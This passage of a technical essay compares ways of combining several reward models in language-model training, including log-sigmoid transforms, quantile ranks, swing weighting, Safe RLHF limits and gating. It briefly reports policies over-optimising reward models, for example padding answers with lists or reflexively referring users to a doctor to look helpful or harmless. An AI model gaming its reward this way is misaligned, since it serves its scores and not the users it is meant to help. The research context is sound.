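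It also matters whether we normalise once over a broad set of options or separately for each decision. Lockhart's rule normalises each decision separately, like within-group standardisation, and is open to the same objection. If a choice is trivial under one theory and a matter of life and death under another, the rule makes the stakes equal.

The case for equal influence is weaker for rewards than for people. People can reasonably demand that nobody's preferences count for more just because of the units used to record them, but a developer doesn't owe equal treatment to the objectives in a reward. The developer may care far more about avoiding dangerous advice than about brevity, and want a small difference in danger to outweigh a large difference in length. Standardising the two scores gives the developer a consistent starting point, but they must still judge how many standard deviations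 of brevity one standard deviation of danger is worth.

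## Can scores be turned into probabilities or ranks that can be added?

Developers can turn reward scores into probabilities or ranks whose sums have a definite meaning, but each conversion assumes how much each objective counts against the others, and someone still has to justify that assumption. Adding the logarithms of probabilities measures the chance that a response is good on every objective, which makes a formatting failure as serious as a safety failure. Adding ranks removes the reward models' arbitrary units but also discards how much better one response is than another.

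### The log-sigmoid transform

Wang and colleagues, who anchor each reward model's scale with a reference response, begin by defining the goal of training. The trained policy should produce what the reference policy would produce if we kept only its good responses. By Bayes' rule, this policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,P(\text{good}\mid x,y).$$

The exact solution of the KL-penalised objective multiplies $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ by $\exp(R/\beta)$ and normalises the result. If $\beta=1$ and the reward $R$ is the logarithm of the probability that the response is good, this solution is $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ conditioned on the response being good.

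To get that probability from a reward model, Wang and colleagues call a response good if a rater would prefer it to the reference response for the same prompt. The Bradley–Terry model then gives

$$P(\text{good}\mid x,y)=\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r^{\text{ref}}(x)\big).$$

Subtracting the reference score removes the arbitrary constant that a Bradley–Terry model can add for each prompt. With several objectives, the response should be good on all of them. If the judgements on different objectives are independent, we can multiply the probabilities, which means adding their logarithms:

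$$R(x,y)=\sum_k \log\sigma\big(r_k(x,y)-r_k^{\text{ref}}(x)\big)=\log P(\text{good on every objective}\mid x,y).$$

Of the two responses that tied at 4.4 when we added their raw scores, the first has a $0.9\times0.9=0.81$ chance of being good on both properties, and the second has a $0.45\times0.99\approx0.45$ chance. With $\beta=1$, training on the transformed sum favours the first by about 1.8 to 1. With $\beta=0.1$, it favours the first by $1.8^{10}$, or nearly 400, to 1, while the raw scores would still tie.

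The transform has this effect because it flattens at high scores. If a response beats the reference with probability $p$, a small increase in its score raises the transformed reward by $1-p$ times as much. For a response at 90% on helpfulness and 45% on safety, a small gain in safety therefore raises the total $0.55/0.10=5.5$ times as much as an equal gain in helpfulness, whereas the two would count equally in a plain sum. The flattening also limits the reward for implausibly high scores. Going from a 99% to a 99.9% chance of beating the reference multiplies a response's relative probability by 10 under the raw score, but by only 1.01 after the transform.

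A related method is based on the Inada conditions from economics, under which an extra unit of a good is worth a lot to someone who has almost none and very little to someone who has plenty. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) transforms each reward in a similar way before adding the rewards together. It reports that the trained models were rated more helpful and less harmful than models trained without the transform.

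### What the probabilities depend on

The transform depends on probability calibration because it needs scores that are true log-odds. Suppose both reward models in the example ranked the responses correctly but gave scores ten times too small. Every probability would be close to 50%, where the log-sigmoid is almost a straight line, and the first response's advantage would shrink from 1.8 to about 1.01. If the scores were twice too large, the advantage would grow to 2.4. The raw scores of some reward models are probably several times too small to be log-odds, so a developer would have to rescale them against human choices before applying the transform.

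The independence assumption applies to judgements of a given response, so objectives can still conflict across responses, as they often do. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, the harmlessness and helpfulness reward models put only 26% of response pairs in the same order. The assumption fails if, say, raters who find a particular answer unhelpful are also more likely to find it unsafe.

Dependence between the judgements makes little difference to the example of Wang and colleagues. However much the judgements overlap, the first response is good on both properties for 80% to 90% of raters, and the second for 44% to 45%. But dependence can reverse the ranking when two responses are closer. Suppose response A beats its references 70% of the time on each objective, and response B 50% of the time on one and 95% on the other. If the judgements are independent, A leads slightly, by 0.49 to 0.475.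 If no rater rejects A on both objectives, only 40% accept it on both, while at least 45% accept B on both.

The choice of references matters even more, because it does much of the work that weights do in a plain sum. Recall the invented scores for the serial-killer prompt, where the refusal scored 0.5 on helpfulness and 2 on safety, and the complete answer scored 3 and 0. Put the safety reference at 1 and try two helpfulness references:

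| Helpfulness reference | Refusal good on both | Complete answer good on both |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 24% |
| 2 | 13% | 20% |

With the lower reference, the complete answer is comfortably helpful enough, so its poor safety score makes it lose to the refusal. With the higher reference, the refusal's unhelpfulness lowers its total more, and the complete answer wins. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the reference has this effect. They add the transformed rewards without weights, because they see no clear interpretation for weighting them, and adjust the references instead.

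Even perfect probabilities and well-chosen references don't measure how serious a failure is. In the example with two 90-to-10 splits, suppose the reference lacks both the table and the toxic-gas warning. An answer that adds only one of them has a 0.9 chance of being good on that objective and a 0.5 chance on the other. The product is 0.45 whether the answer adds the table or the warning, so the transform scores the two answers equally, just as the plain sum did.

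### The helpfulness and harmlessness experiment

Wang and colleagues tested the transform on PaLM-2-XXS, a small Google language model, which they first fine-tuned on the preferred responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data. Their two reward models had 220 million parameters each. They compared the transformed sum with a weighted sum of raw scores, trying helpfulness weights from 0.1 to 0.9 and reporting the best. They used PPO training and best-of-k selection, which samples up to 191 responses and keeps the one with the highest reward.

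A larger reward model, trained on the same comparisons but not used to train the policy, scored the responses. A response counted as a success if it beat the reference policy's median response on both helpfulness and harmlessness. With both PPO and best-of-k, the transformed sum produced more successes than the best weighted sum at the same distance from the reference policy. Its responses were also more balanced, while those from the raw sum often scored high on one objective and low on the other.

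The gains appeared even when the policy had moved only a little from the reference policy. There is little over-optimisation at that stage, so Wang and colleagues credit those gains to requiring responses to be good on both objectives. As the policy moved further, the raw sum's results got worse and the gap became much larger. A possible explanation comes from experiments with one objective at a time, where policies trained on raw scores increasingly wrote lists, which can look helpful, or told users to consult a doctor or therapist, which can look harmless. Policies trained on transformed scores did this much less.

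Both parts of the transform were necessary in a test on helpfulness alone. Subtracting the reference score without applying the log-sigmoid made no difference, as expected, because the reference score is a constant for each prompt. Applying the log-sigmoid with a fixed reference of zero did worse than using the raw score, because a score of zero can be much harder to reach on one prompt than on another.

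The definition of success favours the transform, which maximises the chance of being good on both objectives. The experiment therefore shows that the transform does this better than a weighted sum does, but not that people would prefer this to, say, a large gain in helpfulness with a small loss in harmlessness. Wang and colleagues also set the references using the weights that had worked best in the weighted sum, so the priority between the objectives still came from tuning weights on raw scores. For best-of-k, equal weights had worked best, so they used the median for both objectives. For PPO, a helpfulness weight of 0.6 had worked best, so they raised the helpfulness reference to the 75th percentile.

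### Converting scores to ranks

Ranks avoid the need for accurate log-odds. To estimate a response's quantile reward, Balashankar and colleagues sample $K$ responses $z_1,\dots,z_K$ to the same prompt from the reference policy and count how many it beats:

$$\hat C(x,y)=\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big(\mathbf 1[r(x,y)>r(x,z_i)]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf 1[r(x,y)=r(x,z_i)]\Big).$$

The quantile reward depends only on the order of the scores, so any strictly increasing transformation of them leaves it unchanged, even if the transformation differs from prompt to prompt. We could double the safety scores on cooking questions and cube them on tax questions without affecting training.

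With $K=100$, the number Balashankar and colleagues used, their error bound guarantees with 95% probability that no response's estimated quantile for a given prompt is off by more than

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2\times100}}\approx0.14 .$$

The typical error for a single response near the middle is about 0.05. Halving either figure takes four times as many samples, though the developer can draw them once before training and reuse them.

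A sample of this size is less useful for comparing the very best responses. A response that only one in 1,000 reference responses would beat has a 90% chance of outscoring all 100 samples, which gives it the maximum reward of 1. Once most of the policy's responses are this good on an objective, the quantile reward can hardly distinguish between them. This protects against chasing extreme scores, but it also ends progress on that objective even if large improvements remain possible.

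Training on the quantile reward directly maximises the policy's win rate against the reference policy. Balashankar and colleagues also study cases where one of several sampled responses is selected. For a helpful assistant, a developer might sample four answers and show the best. For safety, an attacker might sample repeatedly until the model gives a harmful answer, so the worst answer matters most. Balashankar and colleagues therefore apply a second transformation to the quantile $u$, such as $e^{10u}$ for the best of four answers and $-e^{-10u}$ for the worst of four. With the worst-of-four function, a step up from the 10th percentile increases the reward about 3,000 times as much as an equal step up from the 90th, while the best-of-four function has the opposite effect.

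In experiments with PaLM-2 models, this improved the relevant win rates by up to 3% for helpfulness, 5% for harmlessness and 8% for summarisation over the best existing methods. The results show that equal differences in rank needn't be equally valuable. The developer had to know how people would use or attack the model before deciding what a change in rank was worth. The results don't show whether quantile rewards are comparable across objectives, because each policy had only one objective.

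### Rare is not the same as better

Because ranks ignore the size of the gaps between scores, a negligible difference on one objective can outweigh a real difference on another. Suppose the reference policy's answers to a gardening question have safety scores evenly spread between 1.00 and 1.02, and helpfulness scores evenly spread between −2 and 2. Consider two answers:

| Answer | Helpfulness score | Helpfulness rank | Safety score | Safety rank | Sum of ranks |
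|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.6 | 0.90 | 1.006 | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| B | −0.4 | 0.40 | 1.019 | 0.95 | 1.35 |

Under the Bradley–Terry model, 88% of raters would find A more helpful, but only 50.3% would find B safer. Training on the sum of ranks, with equal weights and $\beta=0.1$, still multiplies B's probability relative to A's by about 4.5. Within-group standardisation has the same problem.

Converting pass-or-fail checks to ranks and adding them with equal weights makes the checks equally important. Suppose a share $q$ of the reference policy's responses fail a check. A response that passes beats the failures and ties with the rest, so its quantile reward is $q+(1-q)/2$, counting ties as half. A response that fails only ties with the other failures, so it gets $q/2$. The difference is one half whether the check is for a missing heading or for instructions that could kill someone, and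 whether 1% or 99% of responses fail.

### Win rates that keep the size of the gap

A compromise is to average predicted win probabilities instead of counting wins. Lee, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models*, do this for image generators. They call their method CaPO. For each prompt they generate $N$ images with the model they want to improve, and give each image the reward

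$$R_{\text{ca}}(x_i)=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\sigma\big(r(x_i)-r(x_j)\big).$$

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) uses nearly the same average for a single reward on text, with a few reference responses in place of the other images. It does this mainly to keep training stable, since the reward can't exceed 1 and changes most when the score is close to the reference.

This conversion gives the sensible result on the gardening question. All the safety scores become almost exactly 0.5, because no answer is clearly safer than another. The totals are 1.28 for A and 0.93 for B, so A, the more helpful answer, scores higher.

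But expected win rates again depend on the reward models' units. If the safety scores had been 100 times as far apart, in the same order, their expected win rates would have differed much more. No conversion can both reflect the size of a gap and be unaffected by all increasing transformations of the scores, because such a transformation can stretch a tiny gap into a large one.

Lee and colleagues had to invent units for two of their three reward models. The first, which scores overall quality, learned from human comparisons. The second, VQAscore, is the probability that a vision-language model answers "yes" when asked whether the image shows what the prompt describes. To turn two such scores $s$ and $s'$ into a win rate, they used

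$$\frac{s^\alpha}{s^\alpha+s'^{\,\alpha}}$$

and set $\alpha=1$ because it worked well. The third model rates beauty from 1 to 10, and they put its ratings straight into the Bradley–Terry formula. An image that certainly matches the prompt therefore beats one with a 50% chance of matching it by 67% to 33%, while a lead of one point in beauty gives 73% to 27%. With $\alpha=2$, the first split would be 80 to 20 and the better match would count for more than the point of beauty. The three "win rates" all lie between 0 and 1, but nothing in the method checks the second and third against people's choices.

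CaPO improved all three scores. Lee and colleagues used it to train the image model SDXL on 100,000 prompts with 16 images each, averaging the three rewards with equal weights. According to the same reward models, the trained model's images beat the original's on 61.2% of test prompts for overall quality, 54.6% for matching the prompt and 79.2% for beauty. CaPO also beat two existing training methods that use only the order of the images.

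However, the experiments don't isolate the benefit of the conversion, because even the baselines that add rewards add the converted ones. Some of the improvement also came from how CaPO chooses which images to compare in training, which hardly depends on the rewards' units. It takes good examples from the Pareto frontier and bad ones from the opposite frontier, which contains the images that do worst. These frontiers depend only on how the images rank on each objective. Choosing images this way instead of by the highest and lowest sums raised the win rate for beauty from 75.0% to 79.2% and left the win rate for overall quality at 61.2%.

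*Which Preferences to Train On?* uses the same average with an adjustable sharpness $\tau$:

$$\tilde r_j=\frac{1}{B-1}\sum_{j'\neq j}\sigma\big(\tau(r_j-r_{j'})\big),$$

where $B$ is the number of responses in a batch. When $\tau$ is very large, every positive gap counts as a full win and the result is a rank. When $\tau$ is small, the sigmoid is almost a straight line and the result is close to the raw score minus the batch average, in the original units. The method needs the conversion for an adversary that decides which weights to practise on. The adversary looks for weights at which the policy does badly, and without a conversion the objective with the largest scores would dominate its choice.

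Values of $\tau$ from 0.5 to 5 in the conversion gave similar results, and replacing the conversion with min–max scaling produced nearly the same Pareto frontier. The paper concludes that the rank-like conversion isn't responsible for the method's success and only removes the need to know each reward's range in advance. These results are weak evidence about using ranks as rewards, because the policy trains on the raw weighted sum. The effect of requesting "80% harmless, 20% helpful" therefore still depends on the reward models' units. The batch also mixes responses to different prompts, so the arbitrary constants in Bradley–Terry scores can affect the converted values. Comparing only responses to the same prompt would avoid this.

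### What a weight means after the conversion

We can still put weights on converted scores, but their meaning depends on the conversion. A weight on a log-probability is an exponent, because

$$w_h\log p_h+w_s\log p_s=\log\big(p_h^{\,w_h}\,p_s^{\,w_s}\big).$$

If $w_h=1$ and $w_s=3$, the total is the log-probability that one rater judges the response helpful and three independently chosen raters all judge it safe. Fractional weights can't be interpreted this way. The KL penalty also changes the exponents, because training multiplies the reference policy by $p_k^{\,w_k/\beta}$ for each objective. With $\beta=0.1$ and weights of 1, training favours responses as if ten raters had to approve them on each objective.

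Requiring three approvals for safety isn't the same as caring about safety three times as much. With these weights, if a response's chance of being good on safety falls from 90% to 80%, its chance of being good on helpfulness must rise from 60% to 85% to compensate. But if the safety chance falls from 99.9% to 98.9%, a rise from 60% to 62% on helpfulness is enough, even though the share of raters who judge the response less safe than the reference has grown elevenfold. Somebody worried about rare but serious failures would probably want a much larger gain in helpfulness before accepting that change, and no fixed exponent of moderate size would require one.

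If we add the probabilities themselves with equal weights, the sum is the expected number of objectives on which a rater finds the response good. A response with probability 0.6 on both objectives scores 1.20, and one with 0.3 and 0.95 scores 1.25, so the second wins. Adding logarithms favors the first, because its chance of being good on both objectives is 0.36, compared with 0.285 for the second. A weight on a probability is also easier to interpret than an exponent. If safety has three times the weight of helpfulness, a one-point rise in the percentage of raters who find a response good on safety offsets a three-point fall on helpfulness. A weight on a rank sets a similar rate between percentile points, but a percentile point can represent a large improvement on one prompt and almost none on another.

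Before using any of these rules, a developer has to decide whether partial success is acceptable. Multiplying probabilities suits a medical chatbot whose answers are useless unless they are both correct and safe. It makes sense to add them when strength in one objective can make up for weakness in another, as with wit and brevity.

### Matching demonstrations instead of choosing weights

Developers can also avoid setting weights directly by showing the policy examples with the right balance. Rita, Strub and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, reward a response for scoring close to a demonstration $y_d$ for the same prompt, rather than for scoring as high as possible:

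$$R(x,y)=-\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y_d)\big)^2 .$$

With several objectives, they compute the squared difference from the demonstration separately for each, standardise the results and add them. If a response can match the demonstration on every objective, each squared difference is zero, so that response is the best possible under any positive weights and the weights don't need tuning. If no response can match on all objectives, which response is best depends on the weights, and the standardisation sets them.

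Rita and colleagues tested this on summaries of Reddit posts. One reward was a preference model's score and the other penalised each token of length. The usual approach, a weighted sum, required them to try several weights on length until the results resembled the demonstrations:

| | Preference score | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 4.14 | 40.2 |
| Weighted sum with the tuned weight | 4.68 | 50.2 |
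| Matching the demonstrations | 4.23 | 39.4 |

Matching came closer to the demonstrations on both measures without a search for a weight. A language model then graded the summaries on success, factuality, naturalness and verbosity, and both methods' grades were equally close to the demonstrations' grades. The experiment shows that matching can reach a chosen balance with less tuning, but it doesn't test whether that balance is the right one.

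The method assumes that the demonstrations represent the trade-off the developer wants. In this experiment, the demonstrations were summaries that annotators had confidently preferred to an alternative, and the summaries' average scores happened to lie on the Pareto frontier. If demonstrations fall short of the frontier, the method penalises responses that improve on them. A response that scores one point above the demonstration on safety gets the same penalty as one that scores a point below, even if both are equally helpful.

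Matching a demonstration's score also doesn't guarantee matching its quality. If a reward model overrates confident language, a policy could reach the demonstration's accuracy score with a less accurate but more confident answer. Rita and colleagues acknowledge that the method inherits biases from the demonstrations and relies on the reward model's fairness. The method also needs a demonstration for every training prompt, though they suggest that a model could learn to predict the demonstrations' scores.

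Demonstrations may be easier to provide than weights, because a doctor can often write a good answer more easily than say how many points of helpfulness a point of safety is worth. But each answer still reflects decisions about what to include and when to refuse. If doctors make these decisions differently, or without thinking about rare harms, the policy will learn the resulting mixture of trade-offs.

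## Where can a justified trade-off between objectives come from?

A justified trade-off has to come from people who compare a specific gain on one objective with a specific loss on another. Decision analysts have a procedure for eliciting these comparisons, and developers can also estimate them from judgements of whole responses. Some training methods replace weights with switches, thresholds or limits. Scores don't need to be as comparable for these methods, but each method still depends on some form of calibration, and most still set a trade-off, though less visibly.

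### Asking about swings

Asking people how important safety is doesn't produce a usable weight. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, the British government's guidance for its analysts, gives the example of buying a family car. Safety may matter a lot to the buyers, but it should have little weight in the choice if the cars they are considering are all about equally safe. A weight has to reflect both how far the options differ on an objective and how much that difference matters. Analysts call the difference between the worst and best levels a swing, and setting weights this way is called swing weighting.

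The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* sets out the steps. People imagine an option at its worst level on every criterion and choose the one criterion they would most like to move to its best level. That swing gets a rating of 100, and they rate the others against it. The analyst then rescales the ratings to sum to one.

In an invented example, a user asks a medical chatbot about taking ibuprofen for a sprained ankle. The clinicians start from a vague answer that doesn't warn about stomach ulcers. They would add the warning first, and they judge that making the instructions clear would be worth 40% as much.

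| Objective | Worst answer (score) | Best answer (score) | Value of the swing | Value per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Vague advice (0) | Clear instructions (4) | 40 | 10 |
| Safety | No warning (−1) | Warning (1) | 100 | 50 |

A point of safety should therefore have five times the weight of a point of helpfulness, which gives weights of 0.83 and 0.17. Suppose a new safety model scores the same two answers −2 and 2. The swing is still worth 100 but now covers four points, so each point is worth 25 and the weights become 0.71 and 0.29. The developer only has to score the example answers again with the new model, because the clinicians compared answers, not scores. Weights tuned by trial and error can't be updated this way.

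The calculation assumes that every point within a swing is worth the same. The Government Analysis Function's guide describes a test of this, in which people are asked which level is worth half the swing. In its example of a call-handling system, going from 80 to 100 calls per hour adds 50 points of value, while going from 180 to 200 adds about 10. Reward scores could be just as uneven, since a Bradley–Terry gap measures how consistently raters agree. The developer would also have to repeat the exercise on many prompts. If the clinicians' answers implied a ratio of 5 on one question and 0.5 on another, no fixed pair of weights on these scores could express their judgement.

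### People adjust their weights too little

If the range of an objective doubles and nothing else changes, its swing weight should double relative to the others. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (von Nitzsch and Weber, 1993) varied the ranges in an experiment and found that people changed their weights by less than this. *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) reviews this and similar studies using an index that is 1 for a full adjustment and 0 for none. The average in the 1993 experiment was 0.34.

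How well people's weights reflect the ranges of the attributes depends heavily on how the question is asked. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995) compared three methods. According to Monat's review, the range sensitivity index was 0.12 when people rated importance directly, 0.62 for swing weights, and 0.63 to 0.78 when people made explicit trade-offs between attributes. Fischer's explanation is that people take more account of ranges when they have to compare values across attributes. A slider that asks users how much they care about safety is a direct importance question, so its settings are probably the least sensitive to the range of the safety score.

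Monat shows how this can lead to a bad choice. A car buyer gives price 70% of the weight, and fuel economy, performance and style 10% each. The three cars cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. If we rescale each attribute so that the worst car gets 0 and the best gets 10, but keep the same weights, the cheapest car scores 7.0 overall and the most expensive 3.0. Yet the most expensive car costs only $200 more and is the best on everything else.

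Within-group standardisation has the same flaw built in, because it gives every group of responses the same spread while the weights stay fixed. Monat recommends global scales, whose end points come from the buyer's wider experience instead of the options at hand. Standardising rewards with fixed reference statistics is similar. Monat argues that ordinary importance weights are enough on a global scale, and that swing weights would count the range twice. But a swing weight between fixed end points counts it only once, and people who don't know the end points can't say how much the distance between them matters.

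### Learning the exchange rate from overall judgements

Instead of asking about swings, a developer can show raters whole responses, ask which is better overall, and work out which weights best explain the answers. With two objectives, the model is

$$P(y_1\succ y_2)=\sigma\big(\theta_h\,\Delta r_h+\theta_s\,\Delta r_s\big),$$

where $\Delta r_h$ and $\Delta r_s$ are the first response's leads in helpfulness and safety. If the fit gives $\theta_h=0.5$ and $\theta_s=1.5$, raters treat one point of safety as worth three points of helpfulness. As with the Danish travellers, the noise in the choices drops out of the ratio. The units take care of themselves too, because doubling every safety score would halve $\theta_s$.

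The data must include pairs in which the objectives conflict or vary separately. If the safer response always leads by the same amount on both scores, any two coefficients with the same sum fit equally well. Errors in the scores also distort the ratio, which then reflects both how much people care about each objective and how well its reward model measures it. In the earlier Gaussian example, the second score was three parts noise to one part true quality, so raters who valued both objectives equally would produce a coefficient on that score about a quarter as large as the other.

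A single set of weights may not suit every prompt. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) let the weights vary with the prompt. They first trained their reward model, ArmoRM, to predict ratings on 19 objectives, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. They then trained a small gating network to set a weight for each objective from the prompt, with the weights non-negative and summing to one. For this step they used the Bradley–Terry loss on ten datasets of comparisons showing which response was better overall. Safety can therefore get a large weight for a question about explosives and almost none for an algebra problem.

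Most of ArmoRM's 19 scores rose with verbosity, so a multiple of the verbosity score is subtracted from each before the weights are applied. The multiple is chosen so that the adjusted score is uncorrelated with the verbosity score across a reference dataset. Length may still influence the scores of answers to the same prompt, as Lamparth and colleagues found with another length correction.

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley–Terry model that supplied its base and 89.3 for a model over 40 times its size. These scores don't isolate the effect of the gating, because ArmoRM also learned from ratings and the results include no version with fixed weights. Zhang and colleagues' 2025 joint model also learns a trade-off from overall comparisons, but it has no explicit weights to inspect.

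Learned weights reflect the trade-offs that raters made on the prompts they saw. If half the raters would give up one point of helpfulness for a point of safety and the other half would give up five, weights fitted to all their data together will imply a rate in between, which neither group accepts. A hospital using the model might reject both groups' rates.

There is some evidence that raters find overall judgements harder. When Dai and colleagues asked crowdworkers about each objective separately, the crowdworkers agreed with each other on 69.0% of helpfulness labels and 66.5% of safety labels. Agreement fell to 61.7% when the crowdworkers gave one overall preference. Dai and colleagues attribute the difference to confusion about the tension between the objectives. It could also come from real disagreement about the right trade-off, which separate labels would only hide.

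### Using one score at a time

When Meta trained Llama 2 in 2023, it used either the safety score or the helpfulness score for each response instead of adding the two. It used the safety score if the prompt had been tagged as likely to draw out unsafe answers or if the safety score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. On Meta's safety test data, the 0.15 cutoff had a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.55, so for every 1,000 unsafe responses, it would miss 450 and wrongly flag about 68 safe ones.

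Helpfulness doesn't count on tagged prompts, so this rule needs no exchange rate there. But the cutoff has to mean the same thing on every prompt, which requires an anchored safety scale.

The rule also requires the safety and helpfulness scales to match at the point where it switches between them. Suppose an untagged prompt gets two answers. The first has a safety score of 0.14, which is low enough to be flagged as unsafe, so its reward is that score. The second has a safety score of 0.60 and isn't flagged, so its reward is its helpfulness score, which is only 0.10. The answer flagged as unsafe therefore gets the higher reward. Meta then converted the rewards to log-odds and standardised them, but neither step changes their order. A developer could prevent such reversals by giving every flagged response a lower reward than every unflagged one.

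### Limits instead of weights

Dai and colleagues put a limit on harm and maximise helpfulness within it. Their method, Safe RLHF, solves

$$\text{maximise } \mathbb{E}[R]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[C]+d\le 0,$$

where $R$ is the helpfulness score, $C$ is the cost, and $d$ makes the limit stricter or looser. In practice the policy trains on $R-\lambda C$. The multiplier $\lambda$ rises while the average cost is over the limit and falls while it is under, so the algorithm finds the weight itself.

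With $d=0$, doubling every cost and halving the multiplier would give the same policy, so the method doesn't depend on the unit of cost. It does depend on where zero lies, which Dai and colleagues set using safety labels. Their cost model put 95.6% of test responses on the correct side of zero in the first round of training, but only 84.5% and 85.9% in the next two.

The spacing of the costs also matters, because the limit applies to an average. If nine answers have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of +8, the average is −0.1 and the policy meets the limit, although a tenth of its answers are unsafe. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls this "safety compensation". The cost model's scores determine how many very safe answers offset one dangerous answer, and training the model on comparisons gives no reason to trust that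 rate.

Later methods change the form of the constraint. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF offers no formal guarantee that the trained model meets the cost limit. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), the high-confidence method provides a probabilistic guarantee, and another successor to Safe RLHF constrains the whole distribution of costs. Neither constraint can correct errors in the cost model's harm scores.

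*Certifiable Safe RLHF* objects that the theory behind the changing multiplier guarantees good results only on average over training, and that averaging the parameters of large models is not useful. It instead uses a fixed penalty that applies only when the expected cost exceeds the limit. The unit then matters again, because if the penalty is too small relative to the helpfulness scores, the policy would score higher by exceeding the limit.

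A limit also implies a rate of trade-off between objectives. If the multiplier settles at 3, the final policy gives up three points of helpfulness for each further point of safety. A slightly stricter limit might reduce helpfulness very little or a great deal, and whoever chose the limit may never have considered how much. A developer can check whether the trade-off implied by the final multiplier is acceptable. With more objectives, developers usually still have to choose some weights explicitly. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) uses multipliers for the objectives with hard limits and chosen weights for the rest.

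Dai and colleagues compared Safe RLHF with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. Very high and very low weights improved one objective at the expense of the other. Even the best weights, 1 and 2, did worse than Safe RLHF when GPT-4 judged the responses. If the constrained problem were solved exactly, a fixed weight equal to the final multiplier would give the same policy, so the best weight may have fallen between the tested values, or changing the weight during training may help in practice. Over three rounds of Safe RLHF, the share of harmful responses fell from 53.1% to 2.5%, but the constraint wasn't the only cause, because each round also added new training data.

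In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) instead use thresholds to mark the point at which raising a score further stops improving true quality. They train the policy to reach that point but not pass it. They tested this by training GPT-2, a small language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how similar the reply's wording was to the real reply's, and the other measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question.

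The best version held both scores at their thresholds and otherwise kept the policy as close as possible to the reference policy. It beat PPO with fixed weights when each method had ten tuning runs. Thresholds 10% higher or lower gave worse results. The best thresholds for the two scores together differed from those for each score alone because the scores were correlated.

This method doesn't need a common unit, but it needs an outside measure of quality to locate the thresholds. Moskovitz and colleagues used an average of other text metrics, which itself trades those metrics off against each other. A new reward model would need new thresholds. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, also object that the method keeps the policy too close to its starting point because it doesn't identify which responses the reward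 model can judge reliably.

### Making one reward depend on another

When one objective is much easier than another, a developer can withhold the easy reward until the response does well enough on the hard one. Liu and colleagues did this in their mathematics experiment, where a short answer earned the length reward only if it was also correct. With GDPO, adding this condition raised the 7B model's accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, compared with 55.4% before training. It also raised the share of answers over the length limit from 0.2% to 12.3%.

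For individual answers, this removes the trade-off. A short correct answer scores higher than a long correct one, and both score higher than any wrong answer, whatever positive weights the developer chooses. But a trade-off remains in how long a policy reasons before answering. Suppose one policy gets 60% of problems right, always briefly, and another gets 65% right but only half of those briefly. If correctness has a weight of 1 and length a weight of $w$, their average rewards are $0.6+0.6w$ and $0.65+0.325w$. The first policy scores higher only when $w$ is above about 0.18. So the developer's choice of weight still determines how much accuracy to trade for brevity. In the experiments, lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of long answers.

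Gating also needs a meaningful threshold on the hard objective, and correctness has an obvious one. If a developer rewarded helpfulness only in safe responses, the safety score would need a zero point that meant the same thing on every prompt. Any response just below zero would lose its entire helpfulness reward.

### Limiting how far each objective can move the policy

Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, replace weights with limits on how much each objective can change the policy. Their algorithm, MO-MPO, works out a separate improved policy for each objective $k$:

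$$q_k(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\big(Q_k(s,a)/\eta_k\big).$$

$Q_k$ is the expected future reward on that objective from taking action $a$ in situation $s$. The algorithm chooses $\eta_k$ so that the average KL divergence between $q_k$ and the old policy equals a limit $\epsilon_k$ that the developer sets. It then trains a single policy to imitate all the improved ones. If every reward for one objective were ten times as large, $\eta_k$ would be ten times as large too, and the policies would not change.

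For small limits, the divergence is approximately $\sigma_k^2/2\eta_k^2$, where $\sigma_k^2$ is the average variance of $Q_k$ among actions in the same situation. Setting this equal to $\epsilon_k$ gives

$$\frac{Q_k}{\eta_k}\approx\sqrt{2\epsilon_k}\;\frac{Q_k}{\sigma_k}.$$

Each update is therefore close to a weighted sum of standardised scores with weights proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon_k}$, so a developer has to quadruple an objective's limit to double its influence. The method uses one spread for all situations, so it doesn't magnify small differences as within-group standardisation can.

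MO-MPO does not need the objectives' scores to share a unit or zero point, but the sizes of the gaps between scores within each objective must be meaningful. Its limits set how much each objective influences the policy, not how much that objective matters, so an objective whose scores had become mostly noise would keep its full share of influence. Abdolmaleki and colleagues tested MO-MPO on simulated and real robots, not on language models.

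### Can separate values be compared at all?

One objection to scoring values separately comes from philosophy. Ruth Chang distinguishes incommensurable values, which share no common scale, from incomparable options, which can't be ranked. Justice and mercy may be incommensurable, but a state policy of proportional punishment still does more for a government's legitimacy than a traffic warden's merciful decision not to write a parking ticket.

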